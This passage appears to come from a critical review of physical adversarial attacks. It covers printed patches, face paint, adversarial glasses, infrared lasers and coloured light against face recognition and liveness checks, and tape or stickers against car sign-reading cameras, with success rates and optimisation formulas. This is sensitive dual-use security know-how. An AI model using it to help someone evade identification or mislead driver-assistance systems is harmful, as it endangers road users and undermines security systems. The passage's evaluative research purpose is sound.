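3. It keeps the version with the lowest scores and builds the next round on it.

The program keeps the best of the 32 even if all of them make the patch worse, but it also stores the best patch found so far. It sometimes starts again from a blank patch, because locally good choices can lead to a dead end. Without restarts, the success rate on image files fell from 80.7% to 58.0%. The paper reports the number of queries as about 10,000 in one place and 20,000 in another.

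The team used image files to compare the patch with a plain rectangle and with an image of part of another person's forehead. The table gives the share of photo pairs whose similarity scores fell below each network's threshold. The program had used only ArcFace's scores, so the results for the other two networks measure how well the patch transfers.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
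| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The pattern itself clearly matters against ArcFace. But a strip showing someone else's skin already works against FaceNet in 68.2% of cases, so the 86.4% success rate is much weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

For the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The attack succeeded in a frame if a stranger in a large photo collection matched the wearer better than the wearer's own ten reference photos did. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues give no rates for the same people with a bare forehead or a plain patch, so it is unclear how many of these errors the printed pattern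 caused, especially for FaceNet. ArcFace still ranked the right person first in roughly a third of the frames, so a system that combines matches over a minute of video would have many chances to identify the wearer.

The patch's position mattered more than its size. Trimming the top made little difference, but removing the strip just above the eyebrows nearly eliminated the effect. *On adversarial patches* had also found that forehead stickers work better when placed closer to the eyebrows.

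### Stripes and chevrons painted on the face

Paint doesn't have to fit a curved surface the way paper does. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) limited their program to changing the colours, width and angle of stripes and chevrons that a person could paint by hand in 5 to 10 minutes. Because hand painting is imprecise, they also tested slightly different versions of each pattern, which changed most networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

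The team first tested the patterns by using an image generator to paint them onto existing photos. The team then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos from two distances, with the head facing forward, turned to either side and tilted up or down. It tested whether ten networks matched photos of the same person, and the table gives their average accuracy.

| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted volunteers |
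|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The patterns ranked in the same order on the generated pictures as on real faces, but the pictures greatly exaggerated their effect. They suggested that the chevrons would defeat recognition about three times out of four, but on real faces the chevrons did so one time in five. The two FaceNet versions did worst, with accuracies of 49% and 55%. The largest network of the type used in ArcFace still reached 95%. The three transformers, a newer design, reached 91% to 94%, including TransFace, the network for which the program had computed the chevrons.

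Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the threshold. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, so unpainted faces scored well above it. The paint lowered the similarities a lot, but often not below the threshold. They expect the paint to work better against systems that search among billions of people, whose faces are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, since such a system may need a higher threshold, which would make it easier to avoid a match, but they did not test it. Several volunteers reported anecdotally that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint.

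### A patch on a phone screen

In *From Pixels to Reality* (March 2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tested patches on a commercial face recognition camera whose network they could not inspect. They displayed the patches on a smartphone held near the mouth, which avoids the colour errors that printing introduces. They computed each patch using three surrogate models together, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, so that it would not depend on the quirks of any single model. These networks receive faces at only 112 × 112 pixels, so the researchers designed the patch at a higher resolution and shrank it by taking the median of each small block of pixels.

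Five volunteers enrolled in the system. Each volunteer tried five patches five times, for a total of 125 attempts per method. An attempt counted as a success if the camera did not report the right person.

| Pattern on the screen | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| New method with a TV penalty | 56% |
| New method without it | 48% |
| Adversarial Mask | 28% |
| Sibling Attack | 24% |
| FaceOff | 24% |

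Leonenkova and colleagues found that smoother patches did better on the camera and on two online systems. This is evidence against their argument that a screen makes the total variation (TV) penalty unnecessary and that dropping it improves transfer. The difference on the camera could be chance, since it was 70 successes against 60 with only five people. The 28% for Adversarial Mask doesn't measure how well the fabric mask works, because its pattern was designed to cover half a face, not to be shown on a flat screen.

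A phone in front of the mouth hides part of the face whatever it displays. The paper reports that the camera still recognised people behind a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but it doesn't give the number of attempts for these controls, so readers can't tell how much the adversarial pattern contributed to the 56%.

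## Adversarial glasses against phones, access control and commercial face services

An attacker holding someone else's phone knows as little about its face-recognition network as Leonenkova and colleagues knew about their camera's, but gets fewer attempts. The phone requires a passcode after a few failures, so the attacker cannot test thousands of candidate patterns on it, as the program behind the GaP forehead patch did with ArcFace. The pattern has to transfer to the phone within the first few tries.

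### Patterns for a network the attacker has never seen

A pattern often fails to transfer because it exploits a quirk of the surrogate model that the target model does not share. Attackers therefore set up the search so that quirks help less. For impersonation, one formula covers two ways of doing this:

$$\max_p \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\cos\big(f_k(t(A(x,p))),\, f_k(x^{*})\big)\Big]$$

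Here $A$ puts the pattern $p$ on the attacker's photo $x$, $x^{*}$ is a photo of the target person, and $f_1$ to $f_K$ are the surrogate networks. Suppose one pattern gives a similarity to the target of 0.70 on the first surrogate and 0.10 on the second, while another gives 0.45 on both. An attacker with only the first surrogate would choose the first pattern, but one who averages over both would choose the second, because its average is 0.45 rather than 0.40. The second pattern is more likely to work on an unknown network because it relies on something that at least two networks share.

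The random change $t$ alters the image slightly, for instance by resizing it, before each calculation. This is almost the same procedure as expectation over transformation (EOT), but here it is used to keep the pattern from depending on how one network responds to one exact arrangement of pixels, even if the camera never moves.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, found that varied inputs were not enough to make patterns transfer well between networks. They computed eyeglass patterns on one surrogate at a time and pasted them into photos. Changing only the search's starting point, from the attacker's face to the target's, raised the success rate of patterns made on ArcFace from 36.8% to 49.8% on another network, CosFace. Allowing larger pixel changes improved transfer up to about 40 steps out of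 255, then made it worse. Both results suggest that the patterns still fitted the surrogate too closely.

They solved this by allowing only patterns that look like parts of a face. They used StyleGAN2, a generator network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a nonexistent person. The program adjusts this list rather than the pixels. In each round, the generator produces a face, and the program cuts out the region covered by the glasses, pastes it onto the attacker's photo and calculates how to change the list. The face-like patterns were meant to make other networks respond as the surrogate did, whereas Sharif and colleagues had used a generator of realistic glasses to keep people from noticing the attack.

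A test with a generator trained on pictures of cars supports this explanation. Its patterns fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, in 98.5% of impersonation attempts but CosFace in only 9.5%. With the generator trained on faces, the rates were 100% and 58.3%.

The table gives success rates for patterns computed on ArcFace, using 400 pairs of high-quality celebrity photos for each goal. Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, is a commercial system like Face++. The "pixel method" is the search with varied inputs but no generator.

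| Goal | Pattern | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Pixel method | 29.8% | 70.5% | 16.3% | 73.5% |
| Dodging | Face-like | 61.0% | 93.8% | 79.8% | 99.0% |
| Impersonation | Cut from the target's photo | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Impersonation | Pixel method, started from the attacker | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Impersonation | Pixel method, started from the target | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
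| Impersonation | Face-like | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

This attack needed no queries, whereas the 2016 attack on Face++ needed dozens per pattern. But using the glasses region cut from the target's photo as the pattern worked on Face++ in 24.3% of cases, so computing the pattern added only ten percentage points. On a second dataset of lower-quality photos, impersonation with the face-like patterns succeeded in 21.3% of cases on Face++ and 10% on Aliyun.

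The dodging results look much stronger, but they lack a similar control. The pixel method had to stay within 40 steps of the wearer's skin, while the face-like method could replace the region completely. Some of its advantage may therefore come from hiding more of the wearer's face.

Xiao and colleagues also printed glasses for one volunteer and three targets, and scored 100 video frames for each. The face-like patterns reached average similarities to the targets of 0.12 to 0.27 on CosFace and 0.23 to 0.33 on FaceNet, beating the pixel method in five of the six comparisons. The researchers do not report how many frames would have exceeded either network's threshold, and they tested the commercial services only with edited photos.

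### RealAI's claim about 19 Android phones

That study's first author worked at RealAI, a Chinese company that claimed in 2021 to have unlocked 19 Android phones with printed glasses. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a summary of an article published elsewhere, describes the test. The researchers enrolled the same face on 19 Android models, from cheap to expensive, and an iPhone 11. They computed a pattern from the eye region of the enrolled person's photo, printed it and attached it to a pair of glasses. The glasses unlocked all the Android phones in a total of under 15 minutes, but did not unlock the iPhone.

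This is a company's account of its own test. BestHub does not name the Android models or give the number of wearers or attempts. All the phones had the same enrolled face, so the result covers only one victim. In the 2016 and 2019 experiments, success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom, so a second victim might have been much harder to impersonate.

Cut-out photos worked on Face++, so a plain print of the owner's eyes, without any adversarial pattern, might also have unlocked some of the phones. If so, those phones would have a simpler weakness than the one RealAI described. BestHub concludes that any device with face recognition is potentially exploitable, but the only non-Android phone in the test resisted the attack.

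Researchers rarely test these attacks on complete systems. In their survey of physical attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues cite 26 studies in which researchers photographed people in a laboratory and then ran the pictures through a model or online service. They cite only four tests of complete systems, such as a phone's face unlock or the payment app Alipay.

### Why a photo may fail where a person in glasses passes

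An attacker could also hold up a photo of the phone's owner or wear a mask of their face. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) calls this a presentation or spoofing attack and distinguishes it from wearing an adversarial object such as glasses. Liveness checks are meant to stop spoofing, but a person in patterned glasses has a real, moving face and may pass them. The attacker would then only have to fool the matching step.

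How well a liveness check can detect a photo depends on the sensor. An ordinary colour camera records a flat image of everything, so the software has to look for indirect signs, such as the edge of the paper. Some liveness networks learn to estimate the depth of each part of the face from a colour image. During training, developers label pictures of photos as completely flat.

Near-infrared cameras use light just beyond the red end of the visible range, usually from their own lamps. Many screens give off almost none of this light, so a video of the owner played on a phone appears dark in the camera's image. A depth sensor directly measures the distance to many points on the face, so it can distinguish a flat or evenly curved sheet of paper from a real face, where the nose sticks out well beyond the cheeks.

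The glasses can also fail because of the type of sensor. Two inks that look very different to a colour camera may look the same in near-infrared. If a system compares the measured shape of faces, a printed pattern has little effect, since ink does not change the shape. Apple's Face ID, which the iPhone 11 uses, combines near-infrared images with depth. That could explain why RealAI's glasses failed on it, but one phone is too little evidence to be sure.

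Liveness checks that use only colour images can fail even against a printed photo. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked a system that combined a liveness network, a picture-quality test and a face matcher. They printed photos of people, lit the prints with coloured light and photographed them. In normal light, the liveness network accepted 7% of the prints as real faces. Under the coloured-light conditions that worked best for the attack, it accepted 96%, and 88% passed all three stages.

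The team found the colours with a black-box search that used only the liveness network's yes-or-no decisions. The search took about 24,000 queries per photo on average. Some colours worked for many photos, so an attacker could reuse them without a new search. With the best of these, 87% of prints passed all three stages when the light came from the side, but 42% did when the camera was at an angle.

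Commercial liveness checks resisted the attack much better. Cao and colleagues could not make enough queries to search for colours of light, so they submitted 500 photos taken under random colours. One company's model accepted 10.6% and another's 3.2%. They attribute the low rates partly to other requirements, such as having to show the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper. They did not report how many prints the two models accepted in normal light, so the coloured light may not have helped.

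### Glasses for a near-infrared camera

Near-infrared images have one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, and they vary less with room lighting. Some researchers therefore expected near-infrared face recognition to be harder to fool. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested this with the 2016 glasses shape, which Sharif had helped design.

The colour palette from 2016 was no use for this camera, so they printed a scale of greys and photographed it in near-infrared. Only values between 40 and 180, on the 0-to-255 scale, came out reliably. Because these values form one unbroken range, the non-printability score (NPS) is simpler than the one for colour:

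$$NPS(x) = \sum_{i,j}\big[\max(0,\, 40 - x_{i,j}) + \max(0,\, x_{i,j} - 180)\big]$$

A pixel value of 100 adds nothing to the penalty, and values of 20 and 200 each add 20. The program combined this penalty with total variation (TV) and EOT, much as for the earlier glasses.

The systems matched near-infrared photos against stored colour photos of up to 361 people, including the three people who wore the glasses. Each wearer had a separate pair for each goal and network. The researchers took ten photos per pair in a dark room with near-infrared lamps. All the attacks in the table are white-box. LightCNN-DVG is a version of LightCNN with extra training on near-infrared pictures, and LightCNN-Rob is a further version trained to resist patches.

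| Network | People enrolled | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 361 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 361 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 100 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 10 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| LightCNN-Rob | 361 | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| ResNeSt | 361 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Near-infrared imaging alone clearly does not protect a network that the attacker knows. As with the colour glasses, impersonation often worked either in every photo or in almost none. Of the 11 successes against LightCNN-Rob, for example, ten were for one wearer, one was for another and none were for the third. These systems also had no acceptance threshold, and a door lock with one would probably have rejected some of the impersonations.

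The attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker did not know the network. Glasses made for one LightCNN version dodged another in 23% to 63% of photos and impersonated the target in at most 37%. No impersonations transferred to or from ResNeSt, which has a different design. About 40% of the dodging patterns made for LightCNN networks fooled ResNeSt in digital tests, but at most 13% did after printing. Cohen and Sharif had not optimised the glasses for transfer and expected that doing so would raise these rates. They tested only face matching, without a liveness check or a depth sensor.

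### Invisible light instead of ink

Many ordinary cameras also react to some near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so an attacker can use it to change a colour image without wearing a visible pattern. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) shone infrared light onto the wearer's face from small lamps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who developed a competing method, object in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that the physical test in *Invisible Mask* had only one attacker and four successful targets.

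One attack uses glasses with a tiny infrared laser that points into the camera instead of at the face. The light passes through the camera's lenses and forms a bright spot surrounded by rings in the image. The rings alter the embedding and can make the system confuse the wearer with someone else. A stronger beam hides enough of the face to prevent a correct match, and a still stronger one prevents the software from detecting a face. The wearer can adjust the beam while in front of the camera, which isn't possible with a printed pattern.

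The attacker has little control over the shape of this pattern, which makes it hard to impersonate a chosen person. The team first tried every one of 190 power levels without any preparation. On average, 18 of them let a wearer dodge the FaceNet network. For impersonation, 15 people tried all the levels against five randomly chosen targets, which makes 2,850 combinations per target. The numbers of successes were 22, 17, 6, 0 and 0, so even the easiest target gave a success rate of only 0.8%. (The paper gives 2.1% for the target with six successes, but the correct figure is 0.2%.)

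An attacker who doesn't mind whom they impersonate is far more likely to succeed. In a test of the DeepFace network with 1,000 enrolled people, each of the 15 attackers passed as at least one enrolled person.

To avoid trying every level, the program simulates the laser's effect on photos and predicts which levels will work and which attacker suits which target. Wang and colleagues report that attacks prepared this way reach success rates such as 80% within 8 seconds. But the preparation requires white-box knowledge of the network, the camera and the enrolled faces, and choosing the best attacker requires several willing participants. Wang and colleagues also report successful attacks without full knowledge, including on commercial models.

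Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, use ultraviolet emitters mounted on a hat. Their program models the emitters' positions on the curved surface of the head so that the attack can work from several angles. It selects the arrangement by reinforcement learning, trying options and choosing more often those that scored higher. Yuan and colleagues designed the attack for black-box use and report a substantially higher success rate than earlier methods in that setting.

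### What an ordinary attacker could do

Cao and colleagues asked 40 people who work in industry which attacks worried them most. They recruited the respondents anonymously through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The survey compared faint changes to an image file with visible attacks such as patches, projected light and the team's own coloured light.

About 78% of respondents considered the visible attacks more harmful, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All agreed that a threatening attack needs cheap equipment. More than 90% also mentioned simple equipment and the ability to produce many attacks quickly, while only 24% mentioned a method that is simple to understand. Many academic studies instead try to make the changes as hard to see as possible, although visibility matters less at an unattended door.

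Respondents rated patches, which include printed glasses, among the three most harmful kinds of attack. They rated patches less accessible than coloured light because an attacker has to optimise the patch's colours and find the right size and position. The infrared and ultraviolet devices need this kind of computation as well as special hardware.

The survey is weak evidence for how these attacks rank. Cao and colleagues invented the coloured-light attack that ranked first, and they showed respondents descriptions and performance figures before asking for ratings. They report that 96% called it the easiest to carry out, but no whole number out of 40 complete answers gives 96%. The attack's low success rates against the two commercial liveness checks also suggest that an attack can be easy to try but unlikely to work.

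Half of the respondents said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, but that category is too broad to show that anyone has used adversarial glasses outside a test. The glasses are less accessible because making them requires computation, but that obstacle could shrink. According to BestHub, RealAI's researchers warned that if someone published their program, anyone with a single photo of the owner could make a working pair.

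## Altered road signs tested on production cars

A strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85 mph, according to security company McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. McAfee spent 18 months on the research.

The researchers first repeated published sticker attacks on their own classifier, which viewed signs through a webcam. One set of stickers made it label a stop sign "Added Lane". They then switched to speed limit signs, because cars at that time did not brake automatically for stop signs. Their classifier correctly classified an unaltered 35 mph sign with 96% confidence, but stickers made it classify the sign as 45 mph.

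On the Teslas, stickers of this kind made the camera read a 35 sign as 85. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the misreading would stop, but it persisted even when only a short strip of tape on the 3 remained. The strip contained none of the pattern they had computed and probably worked by making the 3 look more like an 8. The result is therefore good evidence that this camera could misread a slightly altered digit, but weak evidence that computed patterns transfer to cars.

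Both cars, a Model S and a Model X, had Tesla's Hardware Pack 1, whose camera system came from Mobileye and used its EyeQ3 chip. The driver could set the cruise control to the speed limit that the camera had read. When McAfee's driver did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The camera had misread the limit by 50 mph, and MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* incorrectly reported that both cars sped up by that amount. The attack worked only if the driver switched on this speed-setting function in a certain sequence, as Beene (2020) pointed out in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*.

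McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of its findings in September and October 2019. Both companies welcomed the research, but neither announced a fix for the cars already on the road. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a human driver too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive the car.

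McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. They could still have misread the number, so this does not refute Mobileye's claim. But a driver who read 85 on a road built for 35 would probably doubt it, whereas the car accepted it.

A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee called its test of that camera very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars in 2020 did not seem to read signs at all. By 2023 at least one Tesla model could read them again, so the tape test is weak evidence about Tesla's later cars.

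### Three published attacks on four cars

A test of one camera generation cannot show whether production cars in general are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024 and presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. Of the earlier studies of printed sign patterns they reviewed, only two had included a production car. Each of those studies used a single model, and one did not name it.

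Wang's group chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were RP2, the method behind the black and white stickers; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019); and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues, 2022). No one had published code for any of them, so the group rebuilt all three with advice from the original developers.

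The rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to compute the patterns. RP2 reached 60.5%, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, and FTE reached 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. SIB reached 84.5%, well above the original 60.5%. Poor reproduction of the attacks is therefore unlikely to explain the later failures, though this check did not test whether the attacks transfer to other models.

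The group computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. This gave six altered versions of each sign. Of the four cars, which the study calls C1 to C4, C1 could read only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. That made five pairs of car and sign, and with six altered versions for each pair, 30 combinations.

On sunny afternoons, the researchers drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 m away, on the empty roof of a car park. They repeated every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

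The table counts the runs in which the car missed the altered sign. The second column gives the transfer rate reported in each attack's original paper.

| Attack | Original transfer rate | C2, stop sign, YOLO v5 pattern | C2, stop sign, Faster R-CNN pattern | All other cars and signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |

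Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The gap is real, but the two rates are not directly comparable because earlier studies generally counted single video frames, while the new rate is based on whole drives.

The original rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its developers had reported success against a commercial vehicle they did not name, but it failed on all four cars. One pattern from RP2, which had the lowest rate, hid the stop sign from C2 every time. C2 still read the 25 mph sign under all six patterns, so the weakness was in one function of the car.

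Wang and colleagues could only guess at the reason. The manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function to avoid false alarms, making it more likely to ignore a doubtful sign, or may use an older network. The group informed the makers of all four cars and agreed to keep the models anonymous.

### Signs that a car remembers for a minute

During the tests, the cars did not simply display whatever the camera saw at that moment. The three that read speed limits showed a new limit only when half of the car had passed the sign, which makes sense because the limit applies from there on. C2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed it. To find out how long a car could remember a sign, Wang and colleagues ran a separate test:

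1. They parked the car and showed it a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. They drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

If a speed limit was no longer in the car's memory, the display would show nothing new as the car passed the sign's location. A stop sign still in memory would stay on the display until the car passed its location, and then disappear.

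C2, C3 and C4 retained the signs in every run, even when they had detected them for only one second and the wait was 60 seconds. C1 lost the stop sign in every run, even when the wait was 20 seconds. Ordinary object tracking would have lost the signs within seconds, so C2, C3 and C4 were using spatial memorization. The longest wait was a minute, so the test does not show the maximum time they can retain a sign.

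### From the share of frames to the share of drives

This memory changes what a per-frame success rate means. Suppose a car needs one second to detect and store a sign that stays in view for $m$ seconds. The car then has $m$ chances to store it. Let $x$ be the attack's per-frame success rate, and assume the attack also succeeds with probability $x$ in each one-second segment, independently of the others.

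A hiding attack has to succeed in all $m$ segments. The chance of this is

$$H = x^m$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has a probability of $(1-x)^m$. Its chance of success is therefore

$$A = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

The table shows the results for five segments.

| Per-frame success | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
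| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

When the two attacks each succeed in 50% of frames, their success rates over a whole drive differ by almost 94 percentage points. At the same per-frame rate, a hiding attack is never easier than the other kind. Since $x$ is at most 1, multiplying it by itself cannot make it larger, so $H$ is never above $x$. For the same reason, $(1-x)^m$ is never above $1-x$, so $A$ is never below $x$.

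Real patterns work better at some distances than at others, which an average success rate doesn't show. A pattern that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other averages 50%. In a car with this memory, that pattern would create a false sign on every drive if used as an appearing attack, but would not hide a real sign on any drive if used as a hiding attack.

To allow for distance, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ bands of equal length and multiply their success rates $f_i$:

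$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the detector can find the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time the car needs to store a sign. The car travels $vt$ while storing one, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances in total and $d/(nvt)$ in each band. If one chance spans several bands, the calculation uses their average.

The next table applies this to RP2 stickers on a printed stop sign, measured outdoors with YOLO v2, the detector the program had computed them for. The middle column gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the stickered sign. The last column comes from an earlier study, published in 2023 by Wang and colleagues, which includes the same measurements for the stickers and a test of an unaltered sign.

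| Distance | Missed sign with stickers | Missed unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |

At 30 mph, a car covers 5 m in 0.37 seconds. If it can store a sign in that time, it has one chance per band, and the attack's success rate is the product of the six values:

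$$0.418 \times 0.100 \times 0.238 \times 0.654 \times 0.999 \times 1.000 = 0.0065$$

The stickers would hide the sign on 0.65% of drives. If the car needs twice as long, it has one chance to detect the sign every 10 m. Averaging neighbouring bands then gives 25.9%, 44.6% and 99.95%, and multiplying these shows that the sign would stay hidden on 11.5% of drives.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how long a car needs to store a sign, but one second was enough in the memory test. Wang's group therefore averaged the stickers' results over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and 20 storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, which gave 6.6%. This average depends on the range of storage times chosen, but it is far below 56.8% for any reasonable range.

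The 56.8% was a poor measure of the stickers' effect. YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, so the near-perfect success at those distances was not due to the stickers. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers had a clear effect only within 10 m. On average, they raised the miss rate by about seven percentage points over the plain sign's.

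The other two attacks, each tested on the detector for which the group had computed it, also lost much of their apparent strength. FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB kept more of its success because it was not very weak in any band. On six research models that the attacks had not targeted, the average for all three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

The new measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhao and colleagues' paper contains both SIB's hiding attack and an appearing attack. Frame by frame, the hiding attack looks about three times as successful on the model it targets. When the calculation includes the car's memory, the appearing attack succeeds on 87.6% of drives and the hiding attack on 45.1%. On the six other models, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%.

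Neither formula covers McAfee's tape, which made a camera misread a sign rather than miss it. The outcome of such an attack depends on which reading the car keeps. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away, and a good view at close range does not correct the error.

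### Why memory cannot be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues say spatial memorization may be one major factor in the attacks' failure on production cars. The calculated 12.6% for unfamiliar models seems to support this, since it is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars than to the 51.6% in the original papers.

The results for the individual cars fit this explanation less well. If memory were the main obstacle, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool because it had no sign memory, but all six patterns failed on it in 18 runs. C2, the only car that any pattern fooled, had sign memory. Poor transfer must therefore matter too, and it may fully explain the failures on C1.

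C1 is an imperfect test because a hiding attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. Even a brief display could make the attack fail, including in a car that soon dropped the sign from memory. A better test would show each car an altered sign for one second at a single distance, as in the memory test. If the car still detected the sign, the pattern had not transferred at that distance, and memory could not explain the result.

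The speed of the tests also makes the two causes hard to separate. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If a pattern had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it would hide the sign throughout about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 66% of drives at 30 mph. The slow tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. They also make the two successes on C2 more impressive, because those patterns kept the sign hidden for much longer than an ordinary drive would require.

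Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. A pattern that works on one drive in five would fail three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 28 failed combinations might have succeeded in a longer test. They cannot all have had a success rate that high, though, because 84 failures in a row would then be practically impossible. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the sunlight would have changed too much. They did not test the attacks in rain, in shade or at night.

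The group estimates that its results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To protect the manufacturers, it says only that it tested four of these five car models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one the group did not test, and assumes that all models of a brand use the same system. Because the cars are not identified, other researchers also cannot repeat the successful attacks on C2 or check whether its manufacturer has fixed the problem.

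Of the study's 30 combinations, 28 failed. The other two only removed a stop sign from a display, and a human driver could still see the sign through the windscreen. UC Irvine's press release (2025) nevertheless quoted Alfred Chen, one of the study's authors, warning that such vulnerabilities can become "a matter of life and death". He also mentioned Waymo's driverless taxis, which the study did not test.

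### What a missed sign does to the driving

A car that brakes for stop signs by itself could cause an accident if it fails to detect one. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulator and found that earlier hiding attacks caused no traffic violations. The group first printed full-size altered stop signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They ran the videos through four detectors and recorded how often each one found the sign in each distance band.

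The simulated car then drove towards a stop sign, and the program deleted detections at the miss rates measured on the real road. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. The rest of the software worked as usual. A tracker connected detections across frames, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system decided what to do, and a controller operated the brakes. Each test consisted of ten drives, and a drive counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

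The group tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames overall, but no car that stopped for the unaltered sign drove past an altered one. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, had reported similar results from its own simulations, in which RP2 and SIB caused no violations and a third attack succeeded only at 10 mph.

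The explanation is the distance at which the car has to start braking, which was about 15 m at 30 mph in the simulation. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB-altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it in time. A tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row (six in Apollo). With a 9.6% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million.

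Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they corrected the unrealistic mix of sign sizes used in the optimisation, which had drawn all sizes equally often. If the car drives at constant speed, the time a sign spends near a given width $s$ in the image is proportional to $1/s^2$, so it spends four times as long around 20 pixels as around 40. They now drew sizes in these proportions.

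The second change limited the optimisation to the distances that affect braking, from where the detector first finds the unaltered sign to where the car can no longer stop in time.

The table gives the share of simulated drives on which the car crossed the line after both changes. The exception is FTE on YOLO v5 at 25 mph, where the rate stayed at zero until the group also added a total variation (TV) penalty. The original attacks had a rate of zero in all these cases. The study excluded speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop even for an unaltered sign.

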